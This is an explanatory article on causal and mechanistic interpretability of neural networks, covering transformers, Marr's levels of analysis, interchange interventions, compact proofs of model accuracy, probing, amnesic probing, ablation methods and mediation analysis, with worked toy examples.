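# Causal interpretability of neural networks: from lists of inputs and outputs to the algorithms that networks implement

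## What a network computes, and how an algorithm can describe it

Causal interpretability is the study of how artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, arrive at their outputs. Researchers change quantities inside a network while it runs and record the effect on its output. They hope to find the algorithm that the network's internal computation carries out, described as a short procedure a person can follow. Much of this work is called mechanistic interpretability. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compared it to trying to recover readable source code from a compiled program.

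### Neurons, layers and transformers

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University use a function that maps any total into the range from 0 to 1. Another common choice, ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The name "neuron" goes back to a simplified model of the human neuron that McCulloch and Pitts published in 1943. Jurafsky and Martin (2020) note in *Speech and Language Processing* that language processing no longer draws on this biological inspiration.

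Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. After that, the weights stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, an architecture that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in a later draft of the same textbook. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks. Each block contains an attention layer and a feedforward layer, which is an ordinary small network with one hidden layer. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's original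 vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues named this running sum the residual stream. After the last block, a final matrix converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

The feedforward layer works on each token separately. Information gets from one token to another only through attention heads, several of which work side by side in every attention layer. Consider the word "it" in "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". From the vector of each token, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at "it" with the keys of "it" and all earlier tokens, and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. In symbols, the weight on token j at position i is

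α(i, j) = softmax over j of (q(i) · k(j) / √d),

where d is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax is the function that makes a set of scores positive and scales them to a total of 1. The head then sums the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, and a further matrix converts that sum into something the attention layer can add to the residual stream at "it". If the weights on "chicken" and "road" are large, the vector at "it" now carries information about both.

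In the original transformer of 2017, the vector for each token had 512 numbers, each attention layer had eight heads, and each feedforward layer had 2,048 hidden neurons. The feedforward part of a single block therefore had about two million weights, and the model was small by later standards.

### Three descriptions of one network

A much smaller network, described in a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab, can illustrate what needs explaining. It takes three numbers and outputs their sum without error. It has a single hidden layer of three neurons, L1, L2 and L3, each connected to every input, and one output neuron connected to all three hidden neurons.

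We can describe this network by listing its output for every input. For example, [1, 3, 5] gives 9 and [4, 5, 6] gives 15. If each of the three numbers is a digit from 0 to 9, the list has 1,000 rows. It doesn't show what happens between input and output.

Another way is to write out the arithmetic in full. The network has nine weights from the inputs to the hidden layer, three from the hidden layer to the output, and a constant for each of the four neurons. These sixteen numbers, with the rule for computing a neuron's activation, determine every activation and output for a given input.

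One can instead give an algorithm that adds the first two numbers to get S1, keeps the third number unchanged as w, and outputs S1 + w.

For some weights, the algorithm is easy to see in the arithmetic. Suppose L3 has a weight of 1 on each of the first two inputs and 0 on the third, L1 has a weight of 1 on the third input and 0 on the others, and the output is L1 + L3, with a weight of 0 on L2. Then L3 is S1 and L1 is w. But there is no particular reason for training to produce weights this simple. Call the inputs x, y and z, keep all the constants at zero, and let L3 be 2x + 2y + z, L1 be x + y + 2z, and the output be one third of L1 + L3. This network adds just as well. On [1, 3, 5], L3 is 13 and L1 is 14, and a third of 27 is 9. Neither neuron has the value 4, the sum of the first two inputs, but we can still recover it as (2 × L3 − L1) / 3. Noticing this already takes some algebra, even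 with all sixteen numbers available.

### Marr's levels of analysis

The idea that one system needs several descriptions is older than these networks. The best-known version is from the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in *Vision* (1982) that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels. He explained the levels using a supermarket cash register.

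Marr called the top level the computational theory, which covers what the device does and why. A cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for two piles separately should come to the same total, and a returned item should cancel out. Together, these conditions define addition. The middle level covers the representation of the numbers and the algorithm that works on them, such as Arabic numerals and the schoolbook method of adding digits from the right and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware. A child with a pencil and an electronic register may follow the same algorithm, and Marr noted that there are often several algorithms for the same task, even with the representation fixed. He described the levels as only loosely coupled, since each leaves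 a wide choice open at the others.

The algorithm fits this scheme better than the other two descriptions of the adding network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) uses Marr's term for this purpose, placing the algorithmic level between the weights and the input-output function.

An input-output list is a poor match for Marr's top level, although the literature often treats the two as the same. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, equates the computational level with the input-output mapping and the goal of the system. But a list doesn't explain why a system computes what it does. If one key of the register were faulty, the list would record the wrong totals, while the theory of the register would still be addition. This difference matters in practice for language models. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku,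 Campbell and colleagues, 2025) starts its top-level analysis from the training objective, which is to predict the next token. An earlier study had derived from that objective that models should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where how common it is should not matter. GPT-4, a model from 2023, showed this effect. Asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. An input-output list would include those failures but not show their cause.

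A network's arithmetic is harder to place among Marr's levels. Ku and colleagues put weights and units at the level of implementation, yet weights are not hardware, and the same weights can run on quite different chips. In an earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr listed four levels, with "mechanisms" between the algorithm and the hardware, and the arithmetic fits better there. Davies and Khakzar (2024) point out in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that one could also call the whole forward pass (the complete calculation from input to output) "the algorithm" and the activation vectors "the representations". They rightly call this use of Marr trivial, because it explains nothing that was unclear before. But it does show that being a step-by-step procedure is too weak a requirement for an algorithm. Researchers want a procedure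 with few variables, each of which means something to the reader, such as "the sum of the first two numbers".

### Causal models and interventions

A recipe like "add the first two, then add the third" describes only what happens when nobody interferes. To compare it with the inside of a network, researchers rewrite it as a causal model. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define a causal model as a set of variables, each with its possible values and a mechanism. The mechanism is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of certain other variables, called its parents. To run the model, one starts with the variables that have no parents and works forward until every variable has a value.

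The algorithm for adding three numbers becomes a causal model with inputs x, y and z and three mechanisms:

- S1 = x + y
- w = z
- output = S1 + w

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced this model as its motivating example, and the Stanford post repeated the example with the inputs [1, 3, 5] and [4, 5, 6].

An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant and lets the rest of the computation run as before. For example, when the model runs on [1, 3, 5], S1 is 4, w is 5 and the output is 9. We can then run it again on the same input but set S1 to 9, its value when the input is [4, 5, 6].

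| Run | S1 | w | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 3, 5] | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| [4, 5, 6] | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| [1, 3, 5], with S1 set to 9 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

The result, 14, adds 4 + 5 from [4, 5, 6] to the final 5 of [1, 3, 5], and is not the correct sum of either input. While S1 stays at 9, changing x or y has no effect on the output, because the intervention has cut S1 off from its parents. Researchers call it an interchange intervention when the new value comes from a run on another input. The input that the model is processing, here [1, 3, 5], is the base input, and [4, 5, 6] is the source input.

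So the causal model specifies more than the 1,000 rows of the input-output list. An algorithm that added the last two numbers first would produce the same rows but would have no S1 to set. Geiger, Harding and Icard take their view of explanation from the philosopher James Woodward, for whom explaining an event means identifying what made a difference to it and answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. On that view, a causal model is the natural way to explain a computation.

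A neural network is also a large causal model. Its variables are the neurons' activations, and the mechanism for each is the neuron's weighted sum followed by its non-linear function. We can therefore intervene on it in the same way. If L3 corresponds to S1 in the adding network, then copying L3's activation from the run on [4, 5, 6] into the run on [1, 3, 5] should also produce 14. With the neat weights described above it does, since L3 becomes 9 and L1 remains 5. One such match is evidence that the network implements the algorithm, but the formal test requires agreement across the whole range of such interventions.

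### Knowing every operation

In most sciences the obstacle to this kind of experiment is access. Geiger, Harding and Icard ask the reader to imagine a neuroscience in which researchers could record every neuron in a brain as finely as they liked and change any of it at will. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have long argued that even then an explanation of thought would be a long way off. For brains the scenario is a fantasy. For artificial networks it is the ordinary working situation of anyone who has the weights, subject to the cost of computing. (Many people do not have them: Ku and colleagues note that the companies behind many leading systems keep the weights to themselves.)

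Someone with the weights of a network knows every operation it performs and can alter any of them, yet may be unable to explain to another person how the network does its task. This puzzle drives the subject. The Stanford post calls it something of a paradox, since one can walk through the calculation line by line, which is a good explanation in a classroom, and still not know whether the model will cope with unfamiliar inputs or treat different groups of people fairly. Marr had made much the same complaint about conventional computers. He thought it pointless to try to understand the fast Fourier transform, a standard method for splitting a signal into its frequencies, by studying the transistors of the IBM machine that runs it. He thought even the program's machine instructions were useless for this purpose until somebody added comments.

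The arithmetic is a complete description. It gives the right output for every input and after every intervention, which most proposed algorithms do not. But it does so one case at a time, and only for someone who carries out the calculation. A person who knows that the network computes S1 + w can predict how the output will change if S1 rises by 5, for any input, without running anything.

That advantage is worth having only if the network really works that way. People can easily think up a plausible algorithm for addition, or for many harder tasks, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues warn against "just-so" stories that have no connection with a model's internal workings. Researchers can measure and manipulate every variable in a network exactly, which they can't do with the weather or an economy, so they can't blame noisy data for a false claim about the network's structure.

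## What a list of inputs and outputs explains, and what it leaves out

Several popular methods for explaining a model's decisions use only its inputs and outputs. LIME, a method from 2016, starts with one input, such as a loan application. It makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula shows which entries mattered most for applications like this one. Counterfactual methods instead search for the smallest change to the input that would change the output, such as the extra income that would have turned a refusal into an approval.

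In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues treat any input-output behaviour as the simplest kind of causal model, with one variable for the input and one for the output. Giving the network an input is an intervention on the input variable. LIME is scored on how closely its simple formula agrees with the network on nearby inputs, so a high score is not evidence about what happens between input and output. For this reason, the narrow definition of mechanistic interpretability in *Mechanistic?* (2024), a paper on the term's meaning, excludes behavioural testing.

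Behavioural evidence can still explain a good deal. Buijsman's *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* gives the example of facial recognition systems that were far less accurate on darker-skinned faces. Researchers traced the gap to training data that consisted mostly of light-skinned faces. More representative data reduced the gap significantly, and nobody had to know how the networks compared two faces. The case for algorithmic explanation must therefore allow that lists of inputs and outputs explain some things. It rests on three arguments, about the size of the list, the inputs that nobody has tried, and the effects of changing something inside the network.

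### The size of the list

An explanation has to be short enough for a person to understand and use. For most interesting tasks, a complete list of inputs and outputs is too long, but an algorithm for the same task may be short enough. If the network follows such an algorithm, it can explain the network's behavior.

A list of inputs and outputs for adding two numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 rows, while the rule (add the units, carry if they reach ten, add the tens) fits in one line. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a list covering only the prompts of exactly ten tokens would need 50,000^10 rows, or about 10^47. A computer filling in a billion rows a second since the Big Bang would have finished about 4 × 10^26 of them.

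The size argument is a reason to look for a short algorithm but not to expect to find one, because its premise that one exists is weak. People know a short rule for addition, but nothing guarantees one for everything a network has learned. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, expects that there often won't be one. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a full explanation of a network may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, and would be used as input to another program.

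A list of inputs and outputs can be shortened without becoming an algorithm, so an algorithm is more than a shorter list. For example, because 27 + 45 equals 45 + 27, we can remove nearly half the rows from an addition table for the numbers 0 to 99, leaving 5,050. The result is still a list, and extending it to three-digit numbers would make it about a hundred times longer, while the rule for adding digit by digit would stay the same. That rule also uses a carry, which appears in no row of the table but which we can look for inside a machine.

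### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose algorithm is a list. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever someone types in a conversation. In his example, programmers write out every conversation that fits into an hour and in which one party's contributions make sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the second sentence of that conversation. After the judge's next remark, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

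The machine would pass the test, but in Block's view it would have "the intelligence of a toaster". He roughly estimates that it would need 10^1500 recorded conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe, but his argument requires only that the machine is logically possible.

Block also described a smaller version, stored as a tree. Conversations that begin the same way share a branch until they diverge, and the programmers store one good reply at each fork. This removes an enormous amount of duplication, but Block thought the result was no more intelligent. The shorter list still records good replies without explaining how anyone finds them.

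When the machine makes a clever pun, the explanation is that one of its programmers, whom Block calls Jones, thought of it and put it on the tape. A person who makes the same pun on the spot produces an identical transcript, but the explanation involves how that person understood the remark and came up with the words. Block also describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. His score sheets show brilliant chess, but the grandmasters came up with all the moves.

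Philosophers dispute whether Block refuted the behaviourist view of intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that if the machine lacks intelligence, the reason lies in its linguistic behaviour and not in its internal processes. One attempt to repair the behaviourist view concedes something to Block by adding the condition that an intelligent system must avoid a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block answered that this is already a condition on the system's internal processing. The point about explanation doesn't depend on who is right, because it requires only two systems that give the same replies for different reasons.

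### Proofs that are shorter than the list

Knowing a network's mechanism should save work, and Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They turned explanations of small transformers into proofs that the transformers reach a minimum accuracy. They trained 151 models, each with one attention head and no feedforward layer, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64^4 possible inputs, about 17 million, which is few enough to test them all.

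In their explanation of the models, the attention weight on a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by one, so the largest number tends to get most of the weight. The head then copies the number it attends to into the output. The order of the four numbers hardly matters.

Each proof consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program computes a number from a model's weights, and the argument shows that, for any weights, this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. The length of the proof is the number of arithmetic operations the program needs. If the explanation doesn't cover part of the model, the program assumes that part takes the values that would reduce accuracy most. A wrong explanation therefore can't produce a false guarantee, but it may produce one that is too low to be useful.

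| Proof | What it takes from the explanation | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing; it runs every input | 2^47 (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The model splits into separate paths, and order hardly matters | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also, attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |

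The cubic proof relies on an attention head computing a weighted average. If a model is right on simplified inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last, and one other), it is also right on the inputs that mix them. The program needs to check only about 64^3 combinations, and it multiplies the weight matrices once instead of once per input. The sub-cubic proof also groups together all numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for the group.

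The cubic proof's guarantee is less than five percentage points lower than that of brute force, and the proof needs about four million times fewer operations. Cutting the operations by a further factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. Gross and colleagues also compared proofs of the same type across models. When a model's attention matched the explanation more closely, the guarantee tended to be higher. The guarantee therefore measures how well the explanation fits. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test of accuracy and simplicity together.

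The method has trouble with small errors. When Gross and colleagues replaced several matrices with simplified versions, each replacement was nearly exact. But the program had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way, so its bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee was worthless. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't accumulate in a real network. If so, explaining why a network's departures from a rule are harmless may take much more space than stating the rule itself.

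*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) later applied the method to a harder task, studying transformers that add two numbers and output the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had established what the feedforward layer does by running it on every input. Yip and colleagues call this a "null interpretation" because it gives no understanding of how the layer works. They found that the layer approximates an integral, with each neuron supplying the area of one rectangle under a curve. This let them bound the layer's error without running it on every input, in time proportional to its number of weights.

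Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare rival explanations. Their 100 networks had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. The networks' average accuracy was 100%, so their input-output lists were practically the same. Checking every input by brute force took 2.20 seconds per network on average. A proof based on the team's own explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half the networks and zero for most of the others. On inspection, many of the networks for which the proof failed departed from the explanation in identifiable ways. Among the 55 networks without such departures, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

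A proof based on an earlier team's explanation guaranteed 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues don't treat this as a refutation of the explanation, because their translation of it into a proof may have been too pessimistic. A low guarantee is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, though a high one is strong evidence for it.

None of this has yet been done for the models people use. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build such proofs without writing each one by hand. It starts from a crosscoder, a tool that rewrites the activations of many layers in terms of one shared set of features. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the method gives meaningful guarantees within a single feedforward layer but none for the whole model. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) used automated solvers to check claims about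 circuits at the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. To do so he had to remove the model's normalisation steps and replace attention heads with small programs, so the results hold only for the altered model. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), both proofs and automated verification remain hard to scale to modern transformers.

### Inputs that nobody has tried

We have only a sample of a language model's inputs and outputs. Many different functions fit any such sample but give different outputs for other inputs. The network's computation determines its output for every possible input, so a correct description of that computation also covers the inputs nobody has tried.

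A random sample of a few thousand inputs gives a good estimate of a network's average accuracy on inputs from the same source, whatever happens inside the network. Samples are much weaker evidence about rare events and about inputs of a different kind. *Competing with sampling* gives an invented example in which an AI system's output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds one time in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10^-18, so estimating it from samples alone would take roughly 10^18 of them. Someone who knows the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the results. This shortcut works only if the conditions are independent, and establishing that requires knowing something about the system's structure.

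ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks, includes a real example, a network with ten weights that picks the smaller of two numbers. For some inputs, the network multiplies each number by a coefficient, and its answer depends on the difference between the results. The coefficients should be equal, but they differ by about one part in 2^11. From this ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2^11, or 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

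In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm for wide networks with random weights that estimates a network's average output from its weights alone. It starts with the distribution of the inputs and approximates, layer by layer, the means, correlations and higher-order statistics of the activations. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was in some cases more than 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage was larger for rarer events.

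But random networks have learned nothing, and trained ones are much harder to analyze, so the advantage over sampling is still mostly unproven. When ARC released AlgZoo, the largest model it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. For a model with 432 parameters, trained to find the position of the second-largest of ten numbers, ARC had no estimate from the weights that could match ordinary sampling, and said that producing one would be a major breakthrough.

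When a network has few possible inputs, testing all of them can be enough. Running an adding network on all 10,000 pairs shows what it will output for each, and checking the permutation networks took just over two seconds. But a finite set of inputs can be far too large to test. There are 2^784, or about 10^236, black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels. For sets like this, one can instead prove that a property holds over a whole region of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for vision models, finding circuits that provably agree with the full model throughout a region. Such proofs work from the network's weights, so they use more than a list of inputs and outputs.

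A more serious difficulty is that researchers usually check explanations on samples too. Many interpretations of language models rely on substitute networks, which are trained to reproduce part of a model's activations using a few active features, each with a label that people can understand. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced one word of a sentence with a synonym and compared the substitute's 20 most active features before and after. Overlap, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number in either set, fell to between 0.27 and 0.70 in the worst-affected layer, depending on the model and the type of substitute. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, overlap fell to between 0.05 and 0.38. In one case, features about growing a pathogen were replaced by features about workplace culture.

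Some of the change comes from the language models themselves. GPT-2 changed its own next-word prediction for 21% of the single-word replacements. But the substitutes also failed to match the models closely, and the mismatch grew in later layers. Retraining one substitute for GPT-2 to resist these attacks cut the proven limit on the mismatch by about 90%. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would stay active under such rewording. An explanation checked only on examples may fail on other inputs, just as a list may. It holds for unseen inputs only if it correctly describes the network's computation, and experiments are needed to find out how often mechanisms found in large models meet that standard.

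### One list, two formulas

Even when the list is complete and short enough to read, different algorithms can produce it. These algorithms may respond differently when something inside them breaks or someone changes it, and people do change networks, for example by editing or removing parts. We can't tell from the list which algorithm the network uses, so we can't use the list to predict what such a change will do.

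Two formulas in logic make this concrete. Each takes three inputs, a, b and c, which are either true or false.

- **Formula A:** p = a AND b; output = p OR c
- **Formula B:** q = a OR c; r = b OR c; output = q AND r

The two formulas give the same output for all eight possible inputs. If c is true, both output true. If c is false, both output true only when a and b are true.

Let all three inputs be true, so that p, q and r are true as well. Then force one intermediate value to be false and compute the rest as usual:

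| Value forced to false | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| p, in formula A | false OR true | true |
| q, in formula B | false AND true | false |
| r, in formula B | true AND false | false |

The same holds whenever c is true. In formula A, changing p does not affect the output, while in formula B, setting either q or r to false makes the output false.

Suppose the formula controls a vault door, which should open when two guards both turn their keys (a and b) or when the fire alarm sounds (c). An inspector who tries all eight combinations will find that both designs work. Then one component fails and always outputs false. The door still opens in a fire if that component computes p, but if it computes q, the door stays shut and traps the people inside.

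A person who has a complete list of a system's inputs and outputs, and is certain that nobody will ever alter the system, can predict every output without knowing the algorithm. But the list does not describe what happens after a failure, and the safety of the vault depends on that. The list also leaves out how the intact system gets its outputs, and the 100 permutation networks differed in how they did this.

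The argument holds only if something inside the system corresponds to p or to q. An engineer can point to that component in the vault door. To find out which formula a trained network follows, if either, researchers need to run experiments on its activations and define what it means for activations to correspond to a variable.

### Mathematics or causes

Talk of forcing values and seeing what happens is causal language. Buijsman argues that this language is, strictly speaking, out of place because machine learning systems are mathematical objects. Textbooks introduce such a system as a function that an optimisation procedure fits to data. It is also a piece of software, and the same software can run on many machines. If a chip miscalculates, we say that it executed the program wrongly, not that the program has changed. So the program is abstract, and abstract objects don't cause anything.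 Causes are at work in the computer that runs the network, but Buijsman thinks that explanations of the network are not about them.

Buijsman nevertheless keeps almost all of the causal framework. Under James Woodward's definition, an intervention sets a variable and overrides whatever normally determines it. Roughly, the change must also affect the outcome only through that variable and have no connection with other influences on the outcome. Buijsman finds that a change to a machine learning system can meet all of these conditions once we delete the word "cause" from them. The two formulas support this, because we could work out what happens when p is false using logic alone, without any physics.

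Without causes, however, it is harder to say why explanations run from inputs to outputs and not the other way. Equations can be solved in either direction. If three numbers sum to 9 and two of them are 1 and 3, the third must be 5, but nobody would say that it is 5 because the sum is 9. Counterfactual methods even start from a desired output and compute the nearest input that gives it.

Buijsman attributes the missing direction to the order of execution, in which a program computes some values before others that depend on them. He allows that this order may get its direction from the physical causes at work when a computer runs the program. Whether it does makes little difference to the experiments, because a researcher who overwrites an activation changes the state of a physical machine partway through a run, and only what the machine computes afterwards can change. If the machine is running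 formula B on three true inputs and the researcher sets q to false, the output becomes false, while a, b and c stay the same.

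## Which components cause the output: ablation, activation patching and circuits

A network can contain information that it doesn't use. Take the adding network with the neat weights, in which L3 is the sum of the first two numbers, L1 is the third, and the output is L1 + L3. The remaining neuron, L2, has a weight of 0 on the output, so the output stays the same even if we set L2 to a million. But if L2 has a weight of 1 on each of the last two inputs, it always equals their sum, and someone who recorded only its activation might conclude that the network adds those two numbers first.

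Nobody can tell which components cause an output by inspecting a network with millions of weights, so researchers run experiments. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a model's refusals of harmful requests to show what each type of experiment can establish. If the activations at a layer predict whether the model will refuse, we know only that we can read refusal from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusals on the prompts we tested, but it may not be the only mechanism, and the effect may not carry over to new kinds of prompt.

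### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as its input. To find out whether a layer contains the part of speech of each word, researchers run the network on many sentences, store the vector h at each word, and train the probe on these vectors and the correct labels. A linear probe computes

prediction = softmax(W h + b),

where training adjusts the matrix W and the constants b and leaves the network alone. If the probe labels new words correctly, a linear function can extract the part of speech from the layer.

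However, the probe may have learned the task by itself. If the vector identifies the word, a flexible probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun. To measure this memorisation, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, the network would not have learned to encode them, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

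On the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe was right on 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so the extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising the random labels. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 neurons barely changed the score on real labels but lowered the score on random ones to 80.6%.

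*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control task for being unlike real language. The word "love", for example, can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but it always has the same label in the control task, so the best strategy for that task is pure memorisation.

Whatever controls are added, a probe can't show that a network uses the information the probe recovers. A linear probe on L2 in the adding network would recover the sum of the last two numbers perfectly, but that wouldn't show that the network uses this sum.

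### Removing what a probe finds

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned the probe into an intervention. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and continued until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the commonest label. For a single direction w, the removal step is

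new h = h − (h · w / |w|²) w,

which leaves the part of h at right angles to w. Then they let the network finish its computation. If the network was using the property, its predictions should get worse.

Removing any directions can harm a network's performance, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The network was BERT, a 2018 language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

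| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine labels | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse labels | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

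In the bottom row, a probe could find the starts of phrases far better than chance, yet BERT predicted words slightly better without that information. Removing part-of-speech information, however, did much more damage than removing random directions. The evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations is weaker than Elazar and colleagues suggest, because deleting any 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors ruins most predictions.

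A null result also does not prove that a network doesn't use the removed information. The experiment removed information about phrase boundaries at BERT's last layer, and BERT may have used it in earlier layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add that a network may keep a second copy of the information, or compute the same output in another way.

### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

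Ablation removes a component's contribution, but a neuron or an attention head always has some activation, so the researcher has to choose a replacement value. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of inputs, and resampling ablation uses its activation from a run on another input. Geiger and colleagues point out that resampling ablation is the same operation as an interchange intervention and as activation patching, terms that developed in different parts of the field.

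The choice of replacement value can completely change the answer. Here is the adding network's output after ablating L3, when each input is a digit from 0 to 9. L3 then averages 9, and the resampled value is 2, taken from the input [2, 0, 7].

| Ablation of L3 | [1, 3, 5] | [4, 5, 6] | [0, 0, 5] |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 15 | 5 |
| Zero | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Mean | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| Resampling | 7 | 8 | 7 |

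Mean ablation makes L3 look irrelevant on the input [4, 5, 6], and zero ablation does the same on [0, 0, 5]. Testing many inputs helps with such coincidences, but the methods can still give different results on every input. For example, a neuron might always be 10, and the output neuron might subtract 10 to cancel it. Zero ablation of that neuron shifts every output by 10, while mean and resampling ablation change nothing. Changing nothing is arguably right, because the neuron carries no information about the input.

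*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) avoided zero ablation in language models because later layers may depend on a component's usual value as a kind of constant, and because zero ablation gave noisy results in practice. Mean ablation can also mislead, because the average keeps whatever all the inputs have in common. Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one name occurs twice. Averaging over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, so they averaged over similar sentences with three different names.

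### Needed for a task, or specialised in it

If ablating a component breaks a behaviour, the component still may not be what computes that behaviour. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether ablations reveal what components compute, using a system that engineers already understood.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Atari video game system, which has 3,510 transistors. It treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's behaviours. The experiment removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining 385 transistors were needed for only one game.

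These transistors are parts of simple circuits, such as adders, that any program may use, so it would be misleading to call them "Donkey Kong transistors", as the logic of a lesion study suggests. Only one of the three games happens to need a particular operation when it starts, and a fourth game might need it too. The ablation correctly shows that the game depends on the transistor, but it doesn't show what the transistor computes. Jonas and Kording think lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single mathematical operation, which is a good argument for studying narrow tasks.

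### Total, direct and indirect effects

Ablation measures how the output changes when a component is removed. Often we instead want to know how much of the effect of changing the input passes through that component. Statisticians face the same problem when they study drugs. A drug may cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, and the aspirin may also affect the illness. Statisticians use mediation analysis, with aspirin as the mediator, to separate the drug's direct effect from its effect through the aspirin.

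Let Y be the output, and let z be the component under study. With a base input and a source input, the three effects are:

- total effect = Y(source) − Y(base)
- direct effect = Y(source, with z held at its base value) − Y(base)
- indirect effect = Y(base, with z set to its source value) − Y(base)

With [1, 3, 5] as the base, [4, 5, 6] as the source and S1 as z, the total effect is 15 − 9 = 6. The indirect effect is 14 − 9 = 5, where 14 is the output of the interchange intervention in the first section. The direct effect is (4 + 6) − 9 = 1, so the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect.

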